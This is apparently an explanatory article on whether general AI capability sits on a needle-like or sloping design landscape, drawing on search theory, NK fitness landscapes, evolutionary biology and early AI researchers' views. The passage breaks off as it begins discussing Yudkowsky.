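# Did general capability turn out to sit on a needle-in-a-haystack design landscape?

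## What would it mean for general capability to be a needle in a haystack?

In artificial intelligence (AI), general capability is competence across many kinds of task, including tasks that nobody built the system to do. A chess program has none, while a system that can summarise a contract, write code and plan a journey has a good deal.

People have long disagreed about how generally capable systems are distributed among all possible systems. Some early AI researchers and forecasters expected general capability to appear only in a design that was almost exactly right, so that a design that fell slightly short would do almost nothing. The opposite view is that rough designs have a little general capability and better designs have more. Search theory, which biologists and computer scientists share, has terms for stating this disagreement exactly.

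### Design landscapes

A design space is the set of all possible designs of a system, with a rule for which designs count as neighbours, usually those that differ by one small change. A design landscape is a design space in which every design also has a performance score, pictured as its height. The biologist Sewall Wright introduced this picture in 1932 to think about evolution, with genotypes as the designs and reproductive success as the height. *Visualizing Multimodality in Combinatorial Search Landscapes* (2025) formally defines a landscape with the same three parts: a set of candidates, a function that scores them, and a neighbourhood rule.

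A combination lock with ten dials, each numbered 0 to 9, has a design space of ten billion combinations. Two combinations are neighbours if they differ on one dial. A combination scores 1 if it opens the lock and 0 if it does not, so one with nine correct digits scores the same as one with none. The winning combination has ninety neighbours (ten dials, nine wrong digits on each), and all of them score 0. Anyone without the combination has to try about five billion settings on average, which at one per second takes roughly 158 years.

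The same dials are much easier to set if, as in the children's game, a helper who knows the combination says "warmer" when a turn makes one more digit right and "colder" when it makes one fewer right. The player can then settle the dials one at a time, with at most nine turns of each, so ninety turns are always enough. There is still only one winning combination in ten billion, with the same ninety neighbours, but a near miss now scores better than a wild guess, which it doesn't on the lock. A good design can therefore be extremely rare and still easy to find, provided that the designs around it are better than average.

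Computer scientists use both searches as standard test problems, with a string of n zeros and ones in place of the dials and a string of all ones as the target. Lehre and Oliveto (2017), in *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms*, write them as follows:

OneMax(x) = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

Needle(x) = x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ

OneMax counts the right digits, as the helper does. Needle multiplies all the digits together, so a single zero makes the score zero. Every string but one therefore scores zero, and a searcher who samples those strings learns nothing about where the needle is.

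Needle takes far more steps to search than OneMax. A program that goes through the string from left to right, flips one digit at a time and keeps the improvements solves OneMax with n digits in n steps, according to *Benchmarking Discrete Optimization Heuristics with IOHprofiler* (2019). For Needle with N possible designs, even the best possible strategy needs (N + 1)/2 tries on average, according to the survey *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018). With twenty digits, that means 20 steps for OneMax and about 524,000 for Needle. Each further digit adds one step for OneMax and doubles the number for Needle.

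Here, a needle landscape is one that is flat everywhere except at one design or a tiny group of designs, so near misses score no better than random designs. *The Runtime of Random Local Search on the Generalized Needle Problem* (2024) defines the needle as the target plus every string that differs from it in at most a fixed number of digits, called the needle radius. With twenty binary digits and a radius of one, the needle contains 21 of about a million strings. With a radius of ten, it contains more than half of them, which is too many for the haystack comparison to apply.

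Many landscapes fall between the lock and the game. Lehre and Oliveto analyse one kind, in which the score of a string of n digits rises with each correct digit until only m are wrong, then drops to zero until all of them are right. A simple program that flips each digit with probability 1/n, and keeps the result unless it is worse, climbs easily to the edge of this gap. It then has to wait until it happens to flip exactly the m wrong digits at once, which takes between nᵐ and about 2.7nᵐ tries on average. For a string of 100 digits, a gap of two digits takes between 10,000 and 27,000 tries, and a gap of five takes at least ten billion. So a landscape can slope nearly everywhere and still have a best design that no sequence of small improvements will reach in practice.

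The neighbourhood rule matters too. *Human search in a fitness landscape* (2019) compares several ways of moving through a landscape while keeping the scores the same. The landscape is much smoother for a searcher who changes parts in chunks than for one who flips a single digit at a time, and more starting points have a path to the top. Human designers often change many parts at once, so a landscape that looks jagged one digit at a time may be less of an obstacle to them. The rule makes no difference for a pure needle, because if all the scores but one are equal, no rearrangement of neighbours produces a slope.

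### Neural networks

Nearly all of today's general AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a program that passes data through layers of simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. The weights, which nobody writes by hand, determine what the network does with any given input.

Training sets the weights. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review for *Nature*, compare the weights to knobs, of which a typical network at that time might have had hundreds of millions. A computer shows the network some examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and calculates for every weight whether a tiny increase would make the error larger or smaller, and by how much. It then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this with new examples until the error stops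 falling. LeCun and colleagues describe the error, averaged over the examples, as a "hilly landscape" over the possible weight values. Low ground is good in their version, so training goes downhill. On a needle landscape, the calculation would give zero almost everywhere, and training would have no direction to move in.

The recipe is the set of choices people make before training begins. It includes the architecture (how the units connect), the data, the optimiser (the procedure that uses the calculated directions to change the weights) and the training objective (the error that training is meant to reduce). The most common architecture for general systems is the transformer, which has a mechanism for picking out the most relevant parts of its input.

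Scale is the size of the network and the amount of data and computation used to train it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the main training stage of a leading system takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing such a system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

### Weights, recipes and scale

The question "Is general capability a needle in a haystack?" has at least three versions, because a "design" may mean a setting of the weights, a recipe, or a scale.

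In the space of weights, a design is one complete setting of a network's weights, with its recipe and size held fixed. A neighbour is the same network with the weights changed slightly. Training searches this space automatically, and each step takes little computation compared with the whole run. A needle here would mean that networks with almost the right weights perform like networks with random ones.

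In the space of recipes, a design is a full set of choices about architecture, data, optimiser and objective, and a neighbour is a recipe with one of those choices altered. Researchers search this space by experiment, by argument and by copying what worked for others. Each trial takes a lot of computation, because a recipe is scored by what the network can do after training, and training is itself an entire search through the space of weights. A needle here would mean that one particular combination of ideas gives general capability and that recipes with one idea missing or slightly wrong give next to none.

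Scale is different again, because it comes down to a few quantities, and developers already know which direction to move in and can do so by spending money. The counterpart of a needle here is a threshold, where performance stays flat as networks grow and then rises sharply at a size that nobody could have predicted from the smaller ones. This is not literally a needle, since performance would presumably not fall back to nothing in a network somewhat larger than that size.

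An answer for one space does not carry over to the others. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) shows how this can happen with a small simulation. In it, an organism's neural network has twenty possible connections and is useful only if every one is set correctly. Evolution alone faces a pure needle in a haystack, with one good network among about a million. Hinton and Nowlan then let each gene take one of three forms: connection present, connection absent, or a switch that the organism sets during its lifetime. The organism learned only by trying random switch settings, and it kept the good network if it ever found it.

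Even this blind search within each organism's lifetime made evolution's search easier. An organism with ten genes right and ten switches open has one chance in 1,024 of success at each attempt. With fifteen genes right and five switches open, it has one chance in 32, so it succeeds sooner and gains more from its success. Selection can therefore favor partly correct genes and improve them gradually. Hinton and Nowlan compared this to looking for a needle when "someone tells you when you are getting close". In their simulation, evolution without learning never found the good network, while evolution with learning found it after producing far fewer organisms than a random search would have required.

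In AI, researchers correspond to evolution and training corresponds to learning. If training can make up for flaws in a recipe, many imperfect recipes will work to some degree, and a problem that would be hopeless for people wiring a network by hand becomes manageable. But Hinton and Nowlan called their own example extreme and unrealistic, and in it, an organism with even one gene fixed wrongly gets no benefit from learning. Whether real training can make up for flaws in real recipes has to be tested by experiment.

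The reverse combination is just as possible. Training might progress smoothly with one recipe and fail with all the others, in which case the recipe would be a needle even though training with it was easy. Or many recipes might work, but only above a size that nobody could afford until recently.

Much of the confusion on this subject comes from conflating the three spaces. Training reliably finds good weights with the recipes people already use, but that doesn't show how hard those recipes were to find. The claim that AI still lacks one crucial idea is about recipes, and a smooth curve of improvement with scale doesn't refute it, because the curve describes recipes without that idea. Actual products make the spaces harder to separate, because developers change several things between releases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that earlier gains came largely from larger models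 and more data, while recent gains have come increasingly from further training after the main stage and extra computation at the time of use. Comparing two successive systems therefore seldom isolates any one space, so experiments that hold the other two fixed are much better evidence.

### Why the shape matters

The shape of the landscape bears on how advanced AI would arrive. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. *Takeoff*, a section of an online textbook on AI safety, distinguishes the speed of this period (how quickly ability grows) from its continuity (whether ability grows along a predictable path or in sudden jumps).

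A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI incident, short of catastrophe, that reveals a danger while there is still time to respond. It generally takes a system strong enough to cause visible trouble but not yet a disaster.

If general capability sits on a needle landscape, we should expect a long run of failures and then a sudden success. We could learn little from the failures about how much longer the search will take. After someone has tried half of a lock's combinations without success, the chance that the next one opens it has only doubled, and is still tiny. Forecasters would have no trend to extend, and the first system with any general capability might have a great deal of it. Researchers would have few weaker versions on which to test safety measures beforehand, and there would be few chances for a less serious incident to alert people to the danger.

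On a sloping landscape, general systems that do many things badly come before any that do them well, so people can use the weak ones, study them and find out how they go wrong. *Takeoff* argues that this gradual progress lets developers correct their safety methods before systems become much more powerful, and makes measures tested on weaker systems more likely to still work on stronger ones.

Progress on a slope can follow a predictable curve and still be very fast. If AI systems take over the work of improving AI, for instance, the weak systems and the strong ones might be only months apart. Progress can also be slow after a needle is found, since a sudden breakthrough could produce a system of roughly human ability that then takes years to improve much further.

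## How is the ruggedness of a landscape measured?

Most landscapes in biology fall somewhere between the combination lock and the guessing game. When Sewall Wright introduced the landscape picture in 1932, he was worried about landscapes with many peaks. A peak is a design that scores higher than all its neighbours. Natural selection carries a species uphill to the nearest peak and leaves it there, even if that peak is low. Wright expected that there would be "innumerable other peaks" that were higher, with valleys in between (quoted in Krug and Oros, 2023, *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes*).

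Ruggedness is how weakly the scores of neighbouring designs are related. A very rugged landscape usually has many separate peaks. Researchers measure ruggedness in several ways, which are easiest to understand on an artificial landscape whose ruggedness the researcher can choose.

### The NK model

The biologist Stuart Kauffman and colleagues proposed the best-known family of such landscapes in the late 1980s, according to *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model* (2025). In their NK model, N is the number of parts in a design, and K is the number of other parts that affect how well each part works.

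To generate an NK landscape, start with N parts that can each be 0 or 1, which gives 2ᴺ designs. For each part, choose K other parts that it depends on. Then give each part a table with one row for every combination of its own setting and the settings of those K others, and fill the rows with random numbers. These are the part's possible contributions, and a design's score is the average of the N contributions that apply to it:

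score = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

With K = 1, for example, part 1 might depend on part 2, so its table has four rows. Suppose that when part 2 is 0, switching part 1 from 0 to 1 raises its contribution from 0.3 to 0.6, but when part 2 is 1, the same switch lowers it from 0.8 to 0.1. Biologists call such interactions epistasis, and they make an NK landscape rugged.

The correlation between neighbours is 1 if neighbouring designs always score alike and 0 if their scores are unrelated. For the NK model, we can work it out by counting how many contributions change when we change one part. That part's contribution now comes from a different row of its table, so it is a new random number. The same happens to every other part that depends on it, and on average there are K of those. So K + 1 contributions are new, and the other N − (K + 1) stay the same.

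If each contribution has variance v, the sum of all N has variance Nv. The two neighbouring designs share N − (K + 1) contributions, which gives their sums a covariance of [N − (K + 1)]v. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives

correlation between neighbours = 1 − (K + 1)/N

The number of peaks is also easy to find at the two extremes. At K = 0, each part has a better setting regardless of the others, so there is one peak, and anyone can reach it by setting the parts one at a time. At K = N − 1, changing any part replaces every contribution, so every design has an independent random score. A design is then a peak if it outscores all N of its neighbours, which has a probability of 1/(N + 1). The expected number of peaks is therefore 2ᴺ/(N + 1), the formula given in *From Royal Road to Epistatic Road for Variable Length Evolution Algorithm* (2007). For a random landscape with 20 binary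 parts, Stadler's *Fitness Landscapes* reports 49,935 local low points, which are as common as peaks. This is close to the 49,932 that the formula predicts.

With ten parts, K = 0 gives a correlation of 0.9 and one peak, while K = 9 gives a correlation of 0 and about 93 peaks among 1,024 designs, or one in eleven. At K = 9, a search that accepts only improvements therefore soon gets stuck. But each peak has the best of eleven random scores, so on average it outranks about 92% of all designs.

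The correlation depends only on how many parts interact, but the number of peaks also depends on which ones do. Suppose ten parts form two separate groups of five, and each part depends on the other four in its group. K is 4, so the correlation is 0.5. Each group is a small random landscape with 32 settings and about 5.3 peaks, and the whole design is at a peak only when both groups are, which gives about 28 peaks. Finding the best design takes at most 64 tries, because a searcher can test the 32 settings of each group separately, whereas it could take 1,024 tries without the groups.

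Mathematicians have proved that the choice of which parts interact affects the number of peaks in a landscape. *Simple sign epistasis and evolutionary detours in fitness landscapes* (2026) finds that this choice can also dramatically change how often one mutation reverses the effect of another. Before these results, researchers had long assumed that the choice hardly mattered. *Local Optima Networks* (2014), for instance, reports no significant difference in the average number of peaks between landscapes where parts interact with their nearest neighbours and landscapes where they interact with random others.

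### Random walks and distances

Nobody can score every design of a large real system, so researchers often estimate ruggedness from a random walk. They start at a random design, change one randomly chosen part at a time, and record the score after each step. The autocorrelation r(s) is the correlation between scores that are s steps apart. For a walk through k designs with scores f₁ to f_k and an average score of f̄, *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025) gives the formula

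r(s) = Σ(fᵢ − f̄)(fᵢ₊ₛ − f̄) / Σ(fᵢ − f̄)²

The upper sum covers every pair of designs s steps apart, and the lower sum covers every design on the walk. On OneMax with 20 digits, the autocorrelation over a long walk is about 0.9 for one step and 0.35 for ten. On a random landscape, it falls to about zero after one step.

These figures differ slightly from those for the NK model, because a walk stays in one landscape while the NK formula averages over all the landscapes the model can generate. For ten parts at K = 0, a walk gives 0.8 and the formula gives 0.9. In a single landscape, each part has only two possible contributions, one above their average and one below, so changing the part always moves its contribution to the other side of that average. In the NK formula, the new contribution is unrelated to the old one.

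A landscape can be smooth and still lead a climber away from the best design. In 1995, Jones and Forrest, in *Fitness Distance Correlation as a Measure of Problem Difficulty for Genetic Algorithms*, proposed a measure that takes this into account. The fitness-distance correlation (FDC) compares each design's score f with its distance d from the best design, counted as the number of parts that differ:

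FDC = covariance of f and d / (standard deviation of f × standard deviation of d)

OneMax has an FDC of −1, since each further wrong digit lowers the score by exactly one point. *Deceptiveness and Neutrality* (2009) gives Jones's rule of thumb that problems with an FDC of −0.15 or below are easy and those at 0.15 or above are deceptive, meaning that scores tend to rise with distance from the best design. We could make OneMax deceptive by awarding a point for each wrong digit and 100 points for getting every digit right, so that a climber would move steadily away from the best design. Between the two thresholds, scores give little or no guidance. *Human search in a fitness landscape* reports that NK landscapes soon fall in this range once K is above 3.

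Researchers can calculate the FDC only if they know the best design, so they can use it on test problems but not on unsolved ones. The FDC also depends on how they measure distance. Altenberg (1997), in *Fitness Distance Correlation Analysis*, demonstrated this with a landscape on which strings score better if they switch less often between 0 and 1, adjusted to remove any visible link between the score and the number of wrong digits. The FDC on this landscape is practically zero, which suggests that no method will do better than random search.

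Altenberg then ran a genetic algorithm, a program that keeps a population of strings and makes new ones from those with higher scores. This one used only crossover, which joins the front of one string to the back of another. It found the best string in every run with 24 digits and in 41% of runs with 50 digits. The successful 50-digit runs took about a million tries on average, out of roughly 10¹⁵ possible strings. When Altenberg measured distance in crossovers instead of wrong digits, the FDC correctly predicted that the problem was easy. So the difficulty of a landscape may depend on the kind of search used.

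### Rugged landscapes and needle landscapes

Neutrality is the extent to which neighbouring designs have equal scores. A neutral network is a connected set of designs with the same score. *Neutral Fitness Landscape in the Cellular Automata Majority Problem* (2008) describes such networks by the number of designs in them, the greatest distance between any two, and how many equal-scoring neighbours each design has. A simpler measure, which *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* calls the neutrality distance, is the longest run of steps on a random walk without a change in score, divided by the length of the walk. A value near 1 means that the landscape along the walk is almost entirely flat.

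Flat ground can help a searcher, who can wander across it without losing anything and may arrive next to an improvement that was out of reach from the starting point. *Deceptiveness and Neutrality* found that adding neutrality, or flatness, makes deceptive landscapes easier and easy ones harder. But wandering helps only if enough improvements border the flat region. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky worried about flat regions where improvements were too rare to find, and the ground around a needle is the extreme case. With twenty binary parts, only 20 of about a million designs differ from the needle in a single part.

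The table compares three landscapes with twenty binary parts. The random landscape is the NK model at K = 19.

| | OneMax | Random | Needle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaks | 1 | about 50,000 | 1 |
| Correlation between neighbours | 0.9 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Fitness-distance correlation | −1 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Neighbours with equal scores | none | none | nearly all |
| Average tries to find the best design | at most 20 | about 524,000 | about 524,000 |

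The needle landscape has the same number of peaks as OneMax but is uncorrelated, like the random landscape. *Effective Fitness Landscapes for Evolutionary Systems* gives it a correlation length of zero because the rest of the landscape contains no sign that the peak exists. Of the measures in the table, only neutrality distinguishes it from both OneMax and the random landscape.

In practice, researchers might not be able to calculate the autocorrelation. A random walk of 1,000 steps has at most about one chance in a thousand of touching the needle. If it misses, every score is zero, and the formula gives zero divided by zero. The researchers couldn't tell from those scores whether the landscape had a needle or was flat everywhere.

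The difference matters most to a searcher who would settle for a good design instead of the best one. On the random landscape, the best of 1,000 random designs is typically in the top 0.1%, and the searcher can identify it by comparing it with the others. On the needle landscape, all 1,000 designs will almost certainly do nothing. If the landscape of AI designs were merely rugged, we would expect many systems with some ability, and lines of research that improve for a while and then get stuck. A needle landscape would produce no such partial successes.

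### How learning turns a needle into a slope

A change in what happens to designs before they receive a score can put a slope around a needle. Hinton and Nowlan showed this with their simulated organisms, which needed twenty correct connections and could learn some of them. Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, repeated the simulation and analysed it in detail. It had 1,000 organisms in each generation, and each one could make up to 1,000 random guesses at its open switches. At the start, about half the genes were switches, a quarter were right and a quarter were wrong. An organism that found the good network after g guesses had a fitness of

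1 + 19 × (1,000 − g)/1,000

An organism that never found it had a fitness of 1, and one that found it almost at once had a fitness of nearly 20. Fitter organisms had more offspring.

In the first generation, the chance that an organism had no wrong genes was 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, so only about three of the 1,000 organisms could succeed. Belew calculated that about two of them would succeed. That was enough for selection to work, because organisms with no wrong genes had more offspring than the rest.

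Learning also helped to preserve success. Without it, an organism that happened to have all twenty genes right would usually fail to pass on the combination, because its offspring would inherit some wrong genes from the other parent. Hinton and Nowlan report that a good organism had, on average, fewer than one good offspring without learning and more than one with it.

*Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) reports that wrong genes disappeared within about 20 generations. About 45% of the genes were still switches by then, and that proportion stayed roughly constant afterward. Hinton and Nowlan's explanation is that an organism with only a few open switches learns the right settings almost immediately, so it gains very little from having them in its genes. Learning creates a slope that is steep far from the needle and nearly flat close to it.

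Learning reduced the number of organisms needed, but not the number of guesses. Twenty generations of 1,000 organisms make 20,000 organisms, far fewer than the million or so possible networks. But with up to 1,000 guesses each, they could have made nearly 20 million guesses, enough to try every network many times over. This helps if a guess takes far fewer resources than a new organism, as Hinton and Nowlan assumed. They also pointed out that where the learning problem has a slope, a method that follows it would do better than random guessing.

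Houghton produced a similar effect without learning. In this version, organisms worked in groups of four, and a group succeeded if, for each of the twenty properties, at least one member had the right gene. Organisms in successful groups had more offspring, and the average number of right genes rose quickly from 6 to 16 and then slowly towards 20. Without the groups, the population never found the good combination. In both simulations, an incomplete design becomes valuable because learning or other group members can supply what it lacks.

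### A rugged landscape that is easy to climb

For decades, biologists theorized about rugged landscapes but measured very few. In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) measured a large one in the bacterium *E. coli*. They edited nine letters of DNA in the gene for an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. Each position can hold one of four letters, which gives 4⁹ = 262,144 variants, and they obtained data for 99.7% of them. They grew the bacteria together in a low dose of the antibiotic and sequenced their DNA before and after. Variants that grew faster made up a larger share of the population at the end.

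The landscape had 514 peaks, about as many as the team would expect in a comparable but completely random NK landscape. Of these, 408 were less fit than the natural version of the gene. Only 74 were high peaks, with resistance to the antibiotic at least a hundred times that of the natural version. If bacteria had ended up on peaks at random, about 14% would have reached a high one.

Papkou and colleagues then simulated a million evolving populations from random starting points, and 76.5% reached a high peak, after fewer than six steps on average. A typical high peak could be reached by uphill paths from 69% of the variants in the landscape, while a typical low peak could be reached from only 28 variants. Quanta Magazine's *Evolving bacteria can evade barriers to peak fitness* (2023) compares the high peaks to Mount Fuji, with its wide slopes, rather than the steep Matterhorn. Stadler had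 noted that higher peaks tend to be reachable from more places even in artificial landscapes, and that the tendency is much stronger when neighbouring scores are correlated.

This result undermines Wright's worry in at least one real case, but the simulations left out a large flat region of the landscape. About 93% of the variants had a non-working enzyme. Papkou and colleagues removed the non-working variants that had no working neighbour and analysed the largest connected group of the rest, which contained 52% of all variants. So the 76.5% applies to populations that started on a slope or right next to one. The study also covers only a tiny segment of one gene, and Papkou and colleagues say that other genes may have landscapes that are harder to climb.

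### Why pictures of landscapes mislead

A drawing of a landscape has only two horizontal directions, so a climber on a low peak is surrounded by valleys. In the *E. coli* experiment, every variant had 27 neighbours, and a large neural network has a direction for each of its billions of weights. Krug and Oros describe a 1931 letter in which the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher argued that true peaks should be very rare in spaces with many directions.

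On smooth ground, a level point is a peak only if the ground curves downwards in every direction. If it curves upwards in even one, a climber can still go higher. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that each direction is equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others. Then one level point in four is a peak when there are two directions, and about one in a million when there are twenty. Real directions are not independent, and Krug and Oros say that biologists are still debating how much intuitions from simple pictures mislead them.

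Extra dimensions also provide many more ways around a valley. From 1997 onwards, the evolutionary biologist Sergey Gavrilets developed the idea of a "holey" landscape, in which working designs with roughly equal scores form connected ridges and failing designs are the holes between them. A population can travel a long way along a ridge without crossing a valley. *Percolation on fitness landscapes* describes such networks as a general feature of landscapes with many dimensions.

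Counting neighbours helps explain why the ridges connect. If working designs are scattered at random and have more than one working neighbour on average, a searcher can usually keep moving from one working design to the next, and large connected networks appear. On a square grid, where each point has only four neighbours, about 59% of points have to work before a connected network stretches across the whole grid. With 1,000 binary parts, each design has 1,000 neighbours, so large networks appear once slightly more than one design in 1,000 works. In the *E. coli* landscape, 7% of variants worked and each had 27 neighbours, so even a random scatter would have given each variant about 1.9 working neighbours.

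Ridges let a searcher move about, but they don't necessarily lead upwards. Krug and Oros give formulas for how often uphill routes exist on a completely random landscape. If a starting design differs from the best one in ten parts, there are about 3.6 million orders in which to change those parts. On average, ten of these routes go uphill at every step if the start is the worst design, but only 0.02 do if it has a middling score.

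Detours make a route to the best design more likely, because a climber who can change a part and later change it back has far more routes to choose from. In a very large random landscape of binary parts, direct routes from the far side of the space are likely only for starting designs very near the bottom of the scoring range. According to the formulas in Krug and Oros, allowing detours gives any start in roughly the bottom 12% a real chance of having a route.

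Some real landscapes have no direct uphill route. Fifteen mutations separate the spike protein of the original COVID-19 virus from that of the Omicron BA.1 variant, and they could have occurred in about 1.3 trillion different orders. Krug and Oros cite a study of how tightly the protein binds, in which none of these routes improved binding at every step. They conclude that ruggedness and ease of climbing have no simple relationship.

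Extra dimensions don't make a needle, the only working design on its landscape, easier to find. They help on other landscapes by giving each design more neighbours, some of which may work or score better. With 1,000 binary parts, a needle has 1,000 neighbours, but they all score zero. The needle is one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible designs, a number with 302 digits.

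## Who expected capability to appear only near a correct design?

Before deep learning, several prominent writers on AI expected half-finished general systems to be nearly useless. Most of them, if not all, made weaker claims than the strict needle-in-a-haystack view, in which capability appears only near a correct design. Their claims sound similar to that view but should be considered separately, because different evidence counts against each.

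### Four claims

The strictest of the four is that general capability is a needle, so that near misses earn nothing.

A missing gear is a small part without which an otherwise complete system fails. A petrol car won't run without spark plugs, but the rest of the car can be in any condition from excellent to barely roadworthy.

A secret sauce is a large undiscovered insight that general intelligence supposedly depends on. Anyone with that insight might get even a crude system to work.

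A critical threshold is a level of ability or knowledge above which a system improves much faster, usually because it helps to improve itself. Progress may be gradual and easy all the way up to that level.

We can write the first three claims as one formula by combining OneMax, which adds up digits, with Needle, which multiplies them:

score = (y₁ × … × yₘ) × (x₁ + … + xₙ)

The y digits stand for essential parts, which must all be right, and the x digits stand for ordinary parts, which add a point each. With one essential part, the formula describes a missing gear. Half of all designs have it, so a searcher who thinks of flipping that digit can soon improve the rest one digit at a time. With twenty essential parts, the formula describes a secret sauce. Getting them all right takes as many tries as finding a twenty-digit needle, but the searcher can then fix the ordinary parts in at most n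 steps. If every part is essential, no ordinary parts remain to add points, and the formula becomes Needle. The formula doesn't cover the critical threshold, which concerns what a system does after it reaches a certain score.

### Minsky's mesas

In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky (1961) imagined a program that adjusts the many inputs of a sealed machine to make its single output as large as possible. The program can change each input slightly to see how the output responds, then adjust the inputs in the direction that increases it most. Minsky valued this method because the number of trial changes grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. Its best-known fault was getting stuck on a peak lower than the highest one.

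He thought the greater trouble with very difficult problems was finding any significant peak at all. A small change to a setting usually made either no difference to performance or a large one. He called this the "mesa phenomenon", after flat-topped hills with steep sides. A program that takes small steps on a mesa wanders without learning anything, and steps long enough to leave the mesa are too long for hill climbing to work.

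Minsky allowed for many mesas, so his landscape is not yet a needle landscape, which would have a single tiny one. He was also describing the problems that programs try to solve, not the space of possible minds. He wrote only that difficult problems "often" have this kind of landscape, and he thought climbing might still work under a different rule for which designs count as neighbours.

Minsky's expectations about minds were less strict. He thought an intelligent machine would probably need a variety of mechanisms arranged in hierarchies, and he doubted that any one simple mechanism, such as hill climbing, could produce an efficient general problem-solver. Neural network training is a kind of hill climbing, so this doubt applies to it directly. He also didn't expect better hardware alone to be enough, since searching every path through a game of chess would involve about 10¹²⁰ moves.

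In a footnote, he also gave a reason for hope. The average switching circuit with n inputs needs about 2ⁿ/n contacts, which is some 36 million for 30 inputs. The large machines that people want to build usually need far fewer, presumably because people assemble them from functions that have already proved useful. Most of a design space can therefore be hopeless without much affecting the part that engineers explore.

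### A threshold of knowledge

Douglas Lenat expected general capability to appear once a system passed a threshold of knowledge. In the 1980s he worked on EURISKO, a program that revised its own rules of thumb. As the economist Robin Hanson explained in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, Lenat concluded that AI researchers overrated architecture and that programs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. So he started Cyc, a project whose staff write down common-sense knowledge by hand, in a form computers can use, until the system knows enough to ask questions, read and learn for itself.

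Lenat and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum argued in the late 1980s that a program must know a great deal about the world before it can do a complex task well. In *Computers versus Common Sense*, Lenat estimated that computers lack millions of pieces of knowledge that people share.

On this view, a system becomes gradually more useful as it gains knowledge, but it can learn independently only after it passes a critical threshold. No single fact is essential, so a system with 90% of the knowledge should be nearly as good as one with all of it. In a 1993 passage that Overcoming Bias reprints, Guha and Lenat describe Cyc as a shared resource for many programs, and such a resource can be useful long before it is complete.

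The difficulty with the claim is that nobody knew where the threshold was. By 2011, when Hanson wrote *Debating Yudkowsky*, Cyc contained a lot of knowledge and still didn't learn fast. Hanson suggested that it might need more knowledge, or that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format. People running such a project can't easily tell whether they haven't reached the threshold yet or are taking the wrong approach.

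### Ten parts that need each other

Ben Goertzel led OpenCog, a project to build general intelligence from several memory systems, each with its own way of learning. In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) tried to explain why researchers couldn't agree on a test for partial progress, such as being halfway to artificial general intelligence (AGI). One proposed test was to walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee. Some researchers thought each such test captured the heart of the problem, while others thought a special-purpose program could probably pass it.

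Goertzel and Wigmore call a property "tricky" if it depends sensitively on the details of how a system is built. They suggest that general intelligence is tricky when computing resources are limited, partly because its components have to help each other, which they call cognitive synergy. In their example, human-level AGI needs ten components. A system with eight is dramatically impaired, and one with six or seven may hardly do anything.

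If each component is either present or absent, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations:

| Components present | Combinations | Ability in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | human level |
| 9 | 10 | not given |
| 8 | 45 | dramatically impaired |
| 6 or 7 | 330 | hardly any |
| 5 or fewer | 638 | not given, presumably none |

Of the 55 designs that lack only one or two components, 45 are already badly impaired, and about 95% of all combinations do almost nothing. A system with eight components still does better than one with six, so this is not quite a needle in a haystack, but performance improves only over the last few steps toward the complete design.

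Whether such a slope helps depends on the number of components. Someone choosing combinations at random would get at least eight of the ten about once in 18 tries. With a hundred components, the chance of getting at least eighty is about one in 1.8 billion. But designers don't choose at random, so a good theory of which components to build could make up for how narrow the slope is.

Goertzel and Wigmore say that reality is almost surely less strict than the example, that no AGI theorist has really proposed such a list, and that there are probably many routes to AGI. They suggest that seven components of another kind might also work, but that a system with only five of those seven would be drastically impaired. On their view, then, there are probably many workable designs, but capability drops sharply around each one.

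They then add a stronger assumption, "tricky cognitive synergy", that for any given task some much simpler system does better than any six of the ten components. This might be because a component flexible enough to cooperate with many others is harder to build than one that works alone, which they say matched their experience with OpenCog. If the assumption holds, special-purpose programs will beat a half-built AGI on every test.

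They infer from this that AGI developers shouldn't worry much about weak intermediate results. Two-thirds of an AGI system may be of little use, just as two-thirds of a human brain may be, so poor results don't necessarily mean a project is on the wrong path.

The inference follows if the assumption is true. Suppose that 95% of projects on the right path show weak results at the two-thirds stage, and so do 99% of projects on the wrong path. Someone who gave a project a 50% chance of being on the right path should lower that estimate only to 49% after seeing weak results. But developers of a hopeless project can use the same argument to discount weak results, and developers on either path have little evidence that they are right. Goertzel and Wigmore say they would love to have a rigorous test and offer their argument only as a possible explanation for the lack of one.

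The comparison with the brain is weaker than it looks. A commenter on the post, who worked in neuropsychological assessment, agreed that planning depends on several processes working together and that damage to any of various brain areas can impair working memory. But the commenter also described how researchers use injuries to particular areas to separate mental abilities into distinct parts, which would be impossible if every injury disabled the whole mind.

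Another commenter, the AI researcher Richard Loosemore, pictured the problem as a map from mechanisms to behaviour. Developers want a small improvement in behaviour to require only a small change in mechanism. Loosemore expected many places where a small improvement would require an enormous change, perhaps one that nobody could find. Developers would keep tuning such a system without improving it, and they wouldn't know why.

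Loosemore thought that even a small improvement in behaviour could require large changes in mechanism, the converse of Goertzel and Wigmore's fear that small changes in mechanism could have large effects on behaviour. In landscape terms, he was describing ruggedness, where a better design exists but is not close to the present one. He also believed that evolution had found a fairly smooth region around the design of the human brain, so he wanted AI designers to stay close to human psychology. Goertzel agreed that the insides of the components were tricky too, but thought that careful analysis could still produce designs that work.

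### What Yudkowsky claimed

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about these questions for more than a decade before deep learning dominated the field, and his claims varied.

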